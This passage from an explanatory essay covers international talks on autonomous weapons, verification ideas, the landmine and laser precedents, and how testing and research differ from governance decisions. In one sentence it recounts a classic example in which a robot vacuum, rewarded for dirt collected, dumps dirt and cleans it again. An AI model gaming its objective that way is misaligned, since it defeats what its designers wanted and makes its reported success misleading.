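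Several important states are harder to classify. China told the same meeting that it supports developing new rules within the Convention, but the ban it has proposed would cover almost no existing weapon. Britain warmly welcomed the experts' work and hoped for "sustained progress", but did not call for negotiations. Turkey opposes a binding treaty and wants any document only to record where states agree.

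### What the Geneva text would prohibit and restrict

Most supporters of a treaty favour a *two-tier approach*, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The Geneva experts took this approach, and their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a nearly complete draft in July 2026.

According to the ICRC, the most important prohibition in that draft applies when the effects of an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the laws of war require. For example, a crew could not launch a munition over a road if it did not know whether passing buses would match the munition's target profile.

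The draft's second tier covers weapons that a force may use. It requires human judgement and control and lists four practical measures for exercising them. Developers must test the weapons in realistic and varied conditions. The functions that identify, select and engage targets must be adequately predictable and reliable, and people must be able to trace and explain what the weapon did.

The draft would change less than it appears to, because its main prohibition refers back to existing law. A state that thinks existing law imposes few limits would give up little by accepting the prohibition. The ICRC called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations but wanted two additions so that the text would do more than restate the law.

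The ICRC's first addition would forbid weapons that a person's presence, proximity or contact sets off, and weapons whose target profile represents people. The first part follows the standard legal definition of an anti-personnel mine, so the ICRC would in effect treat a sentry gun that fires at anyone who approaches like one of these mines. This addition and the ban on unpredictable weapons make up the prohibited tier that the ICRC has proposed since 2021.

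The ICRC gives three reasons for protecting people in particular. It can hardly imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. Police forces might adopt them, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort. Armed groups might also acquire or modify them. Better sensors could weaken the first reason but not the other two, and might make the weapons more attractive to a repressive police force. Even so, a state guarding a long border against a larger army would be giving up a useful weapon, and could fairly ask what it would get in return.

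The second addition would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. Earlier versions of the chair's text contained this limit, but the July draft did not.

The experts adopted their report on 4 September, after a difficult last week. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) gave a similar verdict, that the report understated the progress made but was still enough to start negotiations. The adopted text keeps a characterisation of the weapons, prohibitions, requirements for control and testing, and measures on accountability. States still disagree about what several of its words mean:

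- *"Must."* Turkey put on record, according to the United Nations transcript, that this word only reflects obligations a state already has.
- *"Control and human judgment."* Turkey understands one of the measures under this heading to allow autonomous functions within limits that a person authorised beforehand. A commander could then exercise all of the required judgement before launch.
- *"Is capable of."* Turkey does not regard the characterisation built on these words as binding. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an article on an international lawyers' blog, has the apt subtitle "Consensus Without Agreement?"
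- *"Instrument."* This can mean a treaty or a set of guidelines, which is why everyone could accept it.

### The Seventh Review Conference

The Weapons Convention was designed to be extended through *protocols*, binding agreements on particular kinds of weapon. Its parties adopted the latest one, on unexploded munitions, in 2003. Supporters of a treaty hoped that the review conference in Geneva in November 2026 would order negotiations on another protocol.

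In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). By August 2026 there were more than 70 such countries, 66 of them parties to the Convention (Stop Killer Robots, 2026).

The seven-state bloc proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027 alone. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the CCW committee, suggested 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Both timetables were ambitious, given that the experts had just spent 30 days of formal meetings over three years on a non-binding text.

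Russia blocked the agenda when the conference opened on 16 November. A clear majority then backed a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted it within a year. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces how the wording changed after that. Løvold's newsletter openly favours a treaty, but the changes are clear without its commentary.

| Time | Wording under discussion | What the change meant |
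|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | The starting point |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" | Delegates now disputed every operative part |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" | It would mainly codify existing law and add rules "where appropriate" |
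| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" | It no longer had to be a protocol |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | It no longer had to contain anything binding |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | "Negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had both gone |

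According to Jurist's summary, the final document gives the expert group 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument. The group will then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, and the parties will decide. States therefore did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

Russia raised procedural objections and maintained that existing law already governs these weapons. It also cited an earlier paper in which it had asked for a balance between humanitarian concerns and states' defence interests. The head of its delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept any negotiations. The United States argued for voluntary norms instead of immediate treaty prohibitions.

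Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The total includes states that were only open to negotiating one. This distinction hardly mattered under the consensus rule, because one party's objection would have blocked an instrument even if the other 127 parties supported it.

The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, welcomed the result as a "significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules.

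Calling the new mandate a "significant" advance on the old one seems generous. In 2023 the parties told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group must now write the instrument itself, which is some progress. But the instrument's legal force is as open as it was in 2023, and a state that wants no prohibitions can point out that the mandate does not mention any. Supporters of a treaty will also need consensus twice, first to finish the text and then to adopt it as a protocol.

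### Votes, declarations and summits

The UN General Assembly votes by majority, so neither Russia nor the United States can block a resolution. Its resolutions on autonomous weapons are not binding, but they show how opinion has changed. The figures below are from its First Committee, which handles disarmament and votes before the full Assembly.

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | Main request | States against |
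|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report on states' views | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Consultations in New York | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Finish the experts' text with a view to negotiations | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Advance to negotiations on an instrument | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

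The full Assembly adopted the 2023 resolution by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and the 2024 resolution by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. Support stayed roughly level while the requests became more demanding. For treaty supporters, the largest change in these four years was that the United States voted for the first two resolutions and against the last two.

The October 2026 resolution received 163 votes, but this does not show that 163 states support a treaty. At least 65 of those states were not on the campaigners' list of 98, and the resolution used the word "instrument", which supporters of guidelines can accept as easily as supporters of a ban.

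The Assembly's other advantage is that it includes more than 60 states that do not belong to the Weapons Convention. When it held consultations in New York in May 2025, the chair of the Geneva talks briefed the participants and welcomed those new to the subject (in den Bosch, in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*). If states ever want to negotiate without a veto, the Assembly could give them a mandate by majority vote.

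The American political declaration of November 2023 is voluntary. Governments that endorse it undertake to review the legality of their weapons, train the people who use them, test AI systems for clearly defined uses, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. An earlier version, from February 2023, also called for human control over decisions on using nuclear weapons, but the United States removed that passage before inviting others to sign. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, but Russia and China had not. The declaration has no expiry date and the United States does not appear to have withdrawn from it, but the current US government has shown little interest in promoting it.

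Support for the declarations made at summits on responsible military AI has fallen since 2023. About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action in The Hague in February 2023. A similar number, without China, accepted a more detailed "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in September 2024. In February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit in A Coruña, Spain, signed its declaration. The United States and China did not sign.

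These declarations were adopted as quickly as their defenders promised, but they depended on governments remaining willing to support them. The United States endorsed the first two summit documents and declined the third after a change of president, without having to give notice. Voluntary norms are a poor way to restrain a government that has changed its mind, though they may still help spread good testing practice among armies that want to test well.

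### Whether anyone could check

A treaty limiting autonomy in weapons would be hard to verify, because autonomy may be only a setting in a weapon's software. Two drones can have the same camera, engine and warhead even if only one of them waits for an operator to approve its target. If an army shows inspectors the code, they still have to trust that all its drones run that code and that nobody will replace it later. Nuclear arsenals are easier to inspect, because missiles and silos are large, slow to build and hard to hide.

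States are unlikely to reveal their weapons' code. Turkey said in September that nothing in the experts' report should require anyone to share source code or training data, and other weapons manufacturers probably agree. So researchers and diplomats have looked for ways to check compliance without inspecting the software.

In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armed forces keep a record of each engagement, including the sensor images and the operator's actions, and deposit a *cryptographic hash* of it with an international body. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. It reveals nothing about the file's contents, but changing a single frame of video produces a different hash. If somebody later questioned a strike, the state could hand over the record, and investigators could use the hash to confirm that the record had not been altered since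 the deposit.

Such a system could also support spot checks. If one strike in a hundred lacked the required human decision, inspectors who drew 50 records at random would find at least one such strike about 39 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). With 200 records, they would find one about 87 per cent of the time. This assumes that the records are genuine and complete. A state could fabricate a record before depositing its hash, or deposit nothing for the strikes it wanted to hide, and a jammed drone that explodes on its target may leave no record. Records would therefore work best for establishing responsibility after a known strike, in a state that mostly wants to comply.

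Declared limits would give outsiders more to observe. A state might declare that its loitering munitions never fly for more than 45 minutes, never leave a declared zone and attack only vehicles and radars. Foreign radars could track some of the flights. Investigators could examine the wreckage to see what a munition had hit and work out how much fuel or battery capacity it carried, which limits its flight time regardless of its software. They would find it far harder to establish from the physical evidence who or what chose the target.

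Ease of checking is a reason for treaty drafters to prefer rules about targets, time and place to a general duty of human control. The ICRC's proposed limit to objects that are military by nature would be among the easier rules to check, because a destroyed civilian object, such as a burnt-out bus, is visible to everyone. Its proposed ban on using autonomous weapons to target people would be harder to check, since a state accused of violating it could say that an operator had picked the victims. Investigators would need the record of the engagement to disprove this.

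### Blinding lasers and landmines

States sometimes obey a prohibition even when nobody can verify compliance. In 1995 the parties to the Weapons Convention prohibited laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. The protocol provides for no inspections, and it does not prohibit the lasers that armies use to measure distances and guide bombs, although some of these can damage eyes. A laser's legality therefore depends partly on what its designers intended, which is at least as hard to observe as a software setting. Even so, no state is known to have used purpose-built blinding lasers on any scale in war.

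Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons often cite the success of the ban on blinding lasers, but states gave up little by agreeing to it. A laser that blinds soldiers does little that a rifle or smoke grenade can't, and the Pentagon had prohibited such weapons for its own forces a month before states adopted the protocol. Autonomy, by contrast, lets a drone keep going when the enemy jams its radio link, which in Ukraine can decide whether it hits anything. An army would therefore have far more to gain by violating a ban on autonomy. The laser precedent supports banning something that the major powers can do without, perhaps sentry guns that fire at people, but it lends little support to a ban on autonomous attacks against tanks.

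The landmine treaty is closer to the present situation because it grew out of a failure in the same forum. In May 1996 the parties to the Weapons Convention tightened their rules on mines but could not agree to ban them. That October, Canada invited governments to return to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines, negotiated without a consensus rule. In December 1997, 122 states signed it. The United States, Russia and China have never joined.

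The Ottawa treaty relies mainly on reports from its parties. Each party declares its stockpile every year and destroys it by a deadline, and the other parties may ask for an explanation or send a fact-finding mission. The parties have destroyed more than 55 million mines. The number of countries producing mines fell from more than 50 to about a dozen, and for years even most states outside the treaty used few or none. The United States, for example, used hardly any after 1991. A state that refuses to sign may therefore still change its behaviour.

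In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave the Mine Ban Treaty because they had come to fear an attack by Russia, which had laid mines on a huge scale in Ukraine. Because a withdrawal could not take effect during the war, Ukraine instead announced that it was suspending the treaty, which has no provision for suspension. The five departing states are a small share of the treaty's roughly 165 parties, but they had the most reason to want mines, and a ban most needs to restrain such states.

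A country could break a ban on autonomy more quickly than a ban on mines. If it had only disabled its drones' ability to choose targets, it could restore that ability within hours, whereas a country that had destroyed its mines would need months or years to make new ones, and its neighbours might notice.

### A treaty without the major powers

Løvold concludes that governments serious about binding rules will now have to pursue them outside the Weapons Convention. Russia told the September meeting that taking the subject to another forum would be counterproductive. The main military powers take part in the Convention, which is an advantage, but so far they have used their position there to block binding rules.

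A treaty among willing states would immediately give its parties one text in place of a collection of national policies. It could require them to stop companies on their territory from making or exporting the prohibited weapons. It could also slowly stigmatize those weapons, as the Ottawa treaty did with anti-personnel mines.

This approach also has drawbacks. None of the seven states in the bloc is a leading maker of autonomous weapons, while the United States, Russia and Israel voted against even the General Assembly's request for negotiations, and Turkey rejects binding rules. Export bans would also have limited effect on small drones, because many of their motors, cameras and batteries come from China. A NATO member that signed would need to know whether its officers could help plan an operation in which an American unit used a prohibited weapon. The parties to the treaty on cluster munitions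 faced the same difficulty and wrote a clause that allows joint operations with states that have not joined the treaty.

The balance between these considerations depends on the treaty's terms. A treaty that demanded a high standard of human control over every autonomous weapon would mostly bind states that have few of them, and Poland or Estonia would probably not join. A narrower treaty could prohibit weapons aimed at people and weapons whose effects nobody can predict, require records of engagements, and leave ship-defence guns and anti-tank munitions under lighter rules. More states with substantial armies might sign the narrower treaty because they would give up less. It would also focus on the weapons that the police and armed groups could most easily misuse.

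States could start drafting such a treaty elsewhere without waiting until the end of 2028. The expert group could continue in Geneva at the same time, though small delegations would struggle to attend both. A second text might also make Russia and the United States less willing to delay the Geneva talks. They lose nothing by delaying while there is no alternative, but once other governments are writing rules without them, the Geneva text becomes the only one they can influence.

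## How governance questions differ from research questions

Governments decide what autonomous weapons may do, whether by treaty or in their own orders. AI researchers mostly study other questions. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) lists autonomous weapons under "Law and Ethics Research", alongside privacy and the liability of carmakers. It lists the technical work separately. Verification means proving that a system meets its formal requirements, and validity means ensuring that a system that meets them does not still behave in unwanted ways. Security means preventing intruders from manipulating the system, and control means letting people correct it after it has started to run.

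The entry on weapons is a series of questions. Can autonomous weapons comply with the laws of war? If states want a ban, can anyone define autonomy precisely enough and enforce the ban? If the weapons are lawful, how can an army hold particular people responsible for them? Error-free software would help with legal compliance, but an army would still have to decide whom to hold responsible.

### Five differences

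Research can show what a system is able to do, but governments still have to decide whether to allow it. Engineers can establish that a drone finds tanks without a radio link, but a government can still forbid it to attack them without human approval, even if it works perfectly. Governments can also allow a crude machine to act on its own. Navies let Phalanx guns fire automatically although they do not check the identity of their targets.

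Researchers measure properties of a system, such as its error rate, while governments decide whether to permit its use in a particular setting. A radar-seeking munition has the same software whether it is launched over an empty sea or over a city, but only the sea mission is easy to justify. Scharre (2023) writes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that officials applying the Directive's approval test should consider a weapon in the context of an intended use, because the use can affect the weapon's safety and even its lawfulness. Scharre led the group that drafted the 2012 version of the Directive.

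Researchers rely on measured performance as evidence. Investigators of a strike also need to know whether people made lawful decisions and can answer for them. After the school strike in Minab, investigators could not have learned from a test score for the Maven software who last checked the school's entry in the target data, or whether an officer had the time and authority to reject it.

Researchers settle disputes about performance by measuring again, and a junior scientist with better data can overturn a famous result. Disputes about permission end when someone with authority decides them, whether an official, a legislature, a court or 128 states acting by consensus. Anthropic and the Pentagon were partly arguing about these two different kinds of question. A test could in principle refute Anthropic's claim about reliability, but not the Pentagon's reply that elected leaders should decide.

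Finally, research can be finished in a way that governance cannot. Russell and colleagues cite seL4, an operating-system kernel that its developers checked mathematically against a formal specification. The proof needs no renewal as long as its assumptions hold. Permission to use a munition, by contrast, needs to be reviewed when the munition's mission or the enemy's methods change, or the first time it hits a civilian bus. The army may still owe the victims' families an explanation after it scraps the munition.

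### A classifier that is right 99.5 per cent of the time

Suppose that an army base has a counter-drone system with a classifier, which is software that sorts whatever the radar and cameras pick up into hostile and harmless. In one month it sees 20,000 objects, mostly birds, hobby drones and light aircraft, and 20 of them are hostile drones. It detects 99 per cent of the hostile ones and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the rest. On average, the month looks like this:

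| | Flagged as hostile | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 19.8 | 0.2 | 20 |
| Harmless | 99.9 | 19,880.1 | 19,980 |
| Total | 119.7 | 19,880.3 | 20,000 |

The classifier raises about 120 alarms, of which about 100, or 83 per cent, are false (99.9 ÷ 119.7). The manufacturer could still truthfully advertise it as 99.5 per cent accurate, although software that never flagged anything would be 99.9 per cent accurate.

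Most of the alarms are false because hostile drones are so rare. If the army moved the same classifier to a front line where 2,000 of the 20,000 objects were hostile, the classifier would correctly flag 1,980 of them and wrongly flag 90 harmless objects, so only about 4 per cent of its alarms would be false. The share of false alarms therefore depends on where the army uses the classifier as much as on the software, and researchers in a laboratory cannot measure it without knowing that location.

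Researchers can improve the figures. If they cut the rate of wrong flags tenfold, the base would get about 10 false alarms a month, roughly a third of all its alarms. To bring that share down to one in ten, they would have to limit wrong flags to about 1 in 9,000 harmless objects.

They can also make the classifier stricter. Suppose this cuts wrong flags to 0.1 per cent of harmless objects but means that only 90 per cent of hostile ones are detected. The base would have 20 false alarms a month instead of 100, but two hostile drones would get through each month instead of one every five months. No experiment can show which setting is better, because that depends on what happens after an alarm. If an officer looks at a picture for ten seconds each time, 120 alarms take 20 minutes a month, and the looser setting seems clearly preferable. The main risk is that an officer used to five false alarms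 for every real one may dismiss the real one. If the system jams whatever it flags, some hobbyists will lose their drones. If it fires a gun, the looser setting will make it shoot at 100 harmless objects a month, perhaps including a light aircraft with people aboard.

If a base's automated defence system misses a drone, soldiers on the base are in danger, but its wrong shots endanger people living nearby, who have no say in how the system is set.

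Social scientists can ask people what they would accept. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2020–21 survey in which about 61 per cent of adults across 28 countries opposed fully autonomous weapons. Such a poll can inform a government, but it does not authorise a base commander to accept a given error rate on the neighbours' behalf or make anyone answerable for the light aircraft.

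### Two meanings of autonomy

Researchers who evaluate AI models also use the word "autonomy", but usually to mean how long a task a model can complete alone. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures this as a "time horizon", the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A model that finishes half of the programming jobs that take a skilled person four hours has a time horizon of four hours.

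In weapons policy, a system's autonomy depends on which decisions people have delegated to it, regardless of how long the task takes. A Phalanx engagement lasts seconds, but the gun is autonomous because no person selects the target. An AI agent might spend two days comparing satellite images and drafting an air campaign plan. If officers then select every target themselves, the agent is a decision-support system and is not autonomous in the sense the Directive uses for weapons.

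A longer time horizon means that a model can complete longer tasks, not that weapons have become more autonomous. A government can delegate more decisions to a drone it already owns by changing a setting, without any technical progress. A 50% success rate is convenient for comparing models but far too low for permitting a weapon to fire.

The two meanings are still connected, because the longer a model can work alone, the more choices it makes between one human approval and the next. In the espionage campaign of 2025, for example, people made only a handful of decisions. A rule requiring three approvals per operation would protect less as operations got longer. Rules should instead name the decisions that need a person, such as choosing a target or entering another country's network.

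Some technical researchers study delegation. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, interprets Russell and colleagues' law and ethics list as dealing with "multistakeholder delegation problems", in which several parties entrust tasks to AI systems. That description would suit an alliance whose members share an air defence network, but it is a poor fit for the people who live under the flight path, because they have not delegated anything.

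### Where testing joins the two

Russell and colleagues did not fully separate governance questions from research questions. In their technical section on control, they name weapons platforms and say that keeping meaningful human control over them will require engineering work.

Russell and colleagues' account of verification shows where research and governance questions meet. A proof about a system has the form "if the environment satisfies these assumptions, the behaviour satisfies these requirements". Such a proof may not protect people if the assumptions are false, for instance because the enemy has started flying drones shaped like birds, or if the requirements are bad. Russell and colleagues describe a robot vacuum cleaner that is told to clean up as much dirt as possible, so it repeatedly dumps its dirt on the floor and cleans it up again. Similarly, a counter-drone system required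 to stop everything that flies towards the base without answering a radio call would meet its requirement by shooting down a lost hobby drone.

Mathematicians cannot prove that a requirement is the right one, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check it against. Somebody has to choose the requirement, and if commanders and lawyers do not, a programmer will choose it by default, probably without noticing.

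Testing requires the same kind of decision. The classifier's 99 per cent figure must come from a trial. If the testers flew 100 hostile drones and the classifier missed one, its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 5 per cent. The 2012 Directive required officials to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, while the 2023 text requires "sufficient confidence", which Scharre calls a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, since no test can guarantee how a weapon will perform on every future mission. Statisticians can work out how many drones the testers must fly to reach a given level of confidence, but officials must decide what level is sufficient.

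People who write rules without knowing what testing can show can easily set requirements that no one can prove they have met. For example, a treaty might require that a weapon never mistake a civilian object for a military one. But 3,000 trials without a mistake would show only that the error rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, and no number of trials could show that it is zero, so no manufacturer could demonstrate compliance. States would either ban every such weapon unintentionally or, more likely, ignore the rule.

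Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, give a subtler example. Suppose developers train a targeting model on many kinds of landscape but test it only in temperate Europe, and keep adjusting it until it passes. The adjustments can make it worse in the tropics, even though its training data included tropical landscapes. A rule that calls for "realistic" tests without specifying where to run them would not catch this. Such failures are also hard to notice because nobody can fully determine how a neural network reaches its answers by inspecting it.

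The proposals include stress tests in unfamiliar conditions, audits of failures and monitoring after deployment, under standards that a voluntary international body would keep revising. Governments would do the testing themselves, so they would not have to reveal how their weapons work. The proposals are good, and AI researchers are the right people to design the tests.

The paper goes too far when it suggests defining sufficient oversight by technical performance "rather than philosophical abstraction". Even though the classifier's performance is known exactly, it is still unclear whether anyone should connect it to a gun. The paper would also single out systems that need machine learning to work and that contribute to decisions on lethal force, with or without human approval. This would rightly include advisory systems such as Lavender, which most definitions of autonomous weapons leave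 out. But it would exclude mines and Phalanx guns because they don't need machine learning, even though a person injured by a mine has the same complaint whatever technology set it off.

The US Department of Defense requires weapons to use technologies and data that the relevant staff can audit and explain. Simmons-Edler and colleagues, by contrast, would give real-world performance priority over explanation, because researchers have no settled way to measure how well anyone understands a complex model. They are probably right when the choice is between two classifiers before a war. After a wrongful strike, however, investigators need to know why the aircraft was hit to decide whether somebody was at fault, and good average performance does not explain that. Good launch records could meet part of this need even if nobody understands the network.

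### Research before the reviews begin

The American reviews leave out early research. According to Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons*, Michael Horowitz told reporters in January 2023 that the Directive does not cover "S&T", or science and technology. The outlet says this phase includes laboratory work, pre-prototypes and field experiments.

The text is less categorical, since its stated scope includes the design, development and testing of weapons. The gap comes from the timing of the senior reviews. The first is due only just before a project enters formal development, which for the largest programmes begins at a decision point called Milestone B. The second is due before fielding, which the glossary defines to exclude tests, exercises and experiments. A prototype counts as fielded if an army uses it in combat, but not if it only chooses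 and destroys targets on a test range.

In 2023 this gap covered the most advanced American projects, including the Air Force's drone wingmen and the Navy's uncrewed ships, which were still experimental. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that the department had not yet required any weapon to go through the senior review. Four years later, campaigners asked about the record of reviews, and officials said they could not comment on specific weapons.

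There are good reasons to leave early research alone. If officials should judge a weapon by its intended use, they have little to judge when a laboratory has only an algorithm that recognises vehicles in fog, since the same algorithm might guide an ambulance. Researchers also have to build and test things to produce the evidence that reviewers will later ask for, including evidence that an idea is too unreliable to pursue. Review by three of the Pentagon's most senior officials would also be impractical at this stage, because they could not read every laboratory's proposals.

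Simmons-Edler and colleagues argued in 2024 that policymakers should set limits before anyone develops and deploys systems that exceed them, because going back is much harder. By the first review, a project may have a budget, a contractor with employees in several congressional districts and officers whose careers depend on it. Software makes the problem worse because an experimental targeting model may be nearly identical to the one that soldiers later use, whereas a new missile needs years of engineering after the laboratory stage.

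A reporting rule should probably apply from the point when a project first trains or adapts software to select targets for an armed machine. The project's managers could then send the Pentagon's working group a page stating what the machine would attack, where, and what a person would still decide. They would not need approval, but the officials would learn of the project while it was still easy to change. The rule would not cover general work on vision or navigation.

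### How military use may restrict AI research

The same line matters to researchers who do not want to build weapons. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect governments to treat machine learning as a critical defence technology once their armies depend on it, and then to restrict who may study it, what they may publish and whom they may work with. They compare this with the limits states placed on nuclear scientists' travel and publications.

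They cite as a warning the case of Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist whom the United States expelled early in the Cold War and who went on to found China's rocket programme. They see a similar mistake in American visa bans on some Chinese researchers. They doubt that controls on computer chips would stop autonomous weapons from spreading. The maker of the V-BAT, a drone that can fly in swarms, listed a computing module that performs 100 trillion operations a second, one forty-eighth of the American export threshold at the time. They argue that governments should instead protect trained military models and the battlefield data behind them, which are harder to replace than published algorithms.

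Military funding may change research as much as secrecy does. The 2024 paper predicts that governments will direct more of their funding to work with military uses. The 2025 paper adds that a university laboratory working under military rules may lose control over what it publishes and whom it hires, and that students may gradually move into classified work without clearly agreeing to it. Its proposed remedies include disclosing military funding, separating civilian and military staff, and setting up review boards like those for biosafety and experiments on people. Neither paper recommends that universities refuse all defence money. The 2024 paper suggests treating it like industry money, for which many universities already require ethics training and oversight.

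The 2025 paper also warns that an enemy might lawfully attack civilian AI infrastructure. A data centre that runs a targeting model could well qualify as a military objective. The paper applies the same warning to individual researchers, which seems overstated. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and publishing an algorithm that an army later adopts is not direct participation.

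It is uncertain how many of these effects autonomous weapons will cause. The visa bans and chip controls are real, but they also arose from economic rivalry and from fears about surveillance, espionage and other weapons, so governments might have imposed them anyway. The claims about publishing are mostly forecasts by scientists with an understandable interest in keeping their field open. Their advice on funding is worth following even if the forecasts are wrong, because it takes little effort and students ought to know who is paying for their work.

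### Pledges and refusals

More than 8,000 people signed the open letter that accompanied the article by Russell and colleagues. They endorsed research priorities but made no commitments about weapons. In July 2015, thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed a different open letter, which called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. In 2017, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies from 26 countries urged the United Nations to act.

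In 2018, researchers began to refuse work as well as ask for laws. Academics from 30 countries threatened to boycott KAIST, a South Korean university, over its new military AI centre. They dropped the boycott within days, after the university's president promised not to develop autonomous weapons that lacked meaningful human control. Google gave up Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, after its employees protested. That July, more than 2,000 people and over 100 organisations pledged not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

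Companies have since become less willing to rule out military work. OpenAI lifted its general ban on military use in early 2024. Google dismissed dozens of employees that year after they protested against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with Israel, and in February 2025 it dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons. Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that many institutions have quietly moved away from such declarations, which has worried their staff. Anthropic's refusal in 2026 went against this trend, and the government's response will make other suppliers more hesitant to do the same.

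A refusal works best when the customer cannot easily go elsewhere. KAIST needed foreign colleagues and gave in almost immediately. Google's employees kept their own work out of Maven, which may have been what they most wanted, but they did not stop the project. The Pentagon found other suppliers, and Palantir built the later system that American forces used against Iran.

Researchers have special authority when they object that a system is unreliable, because they can measure its errors and publish them. The public would learn more from a table of the classifier's mistakes than from another signature on a letter. Researchers who would refuse to build even a perfectly reliable weapon are making a moral judgement. They are entitled to act on it, but their expertise gives them no more say over what an army may do than the soldiers on the base or the family in the light aircraft have.
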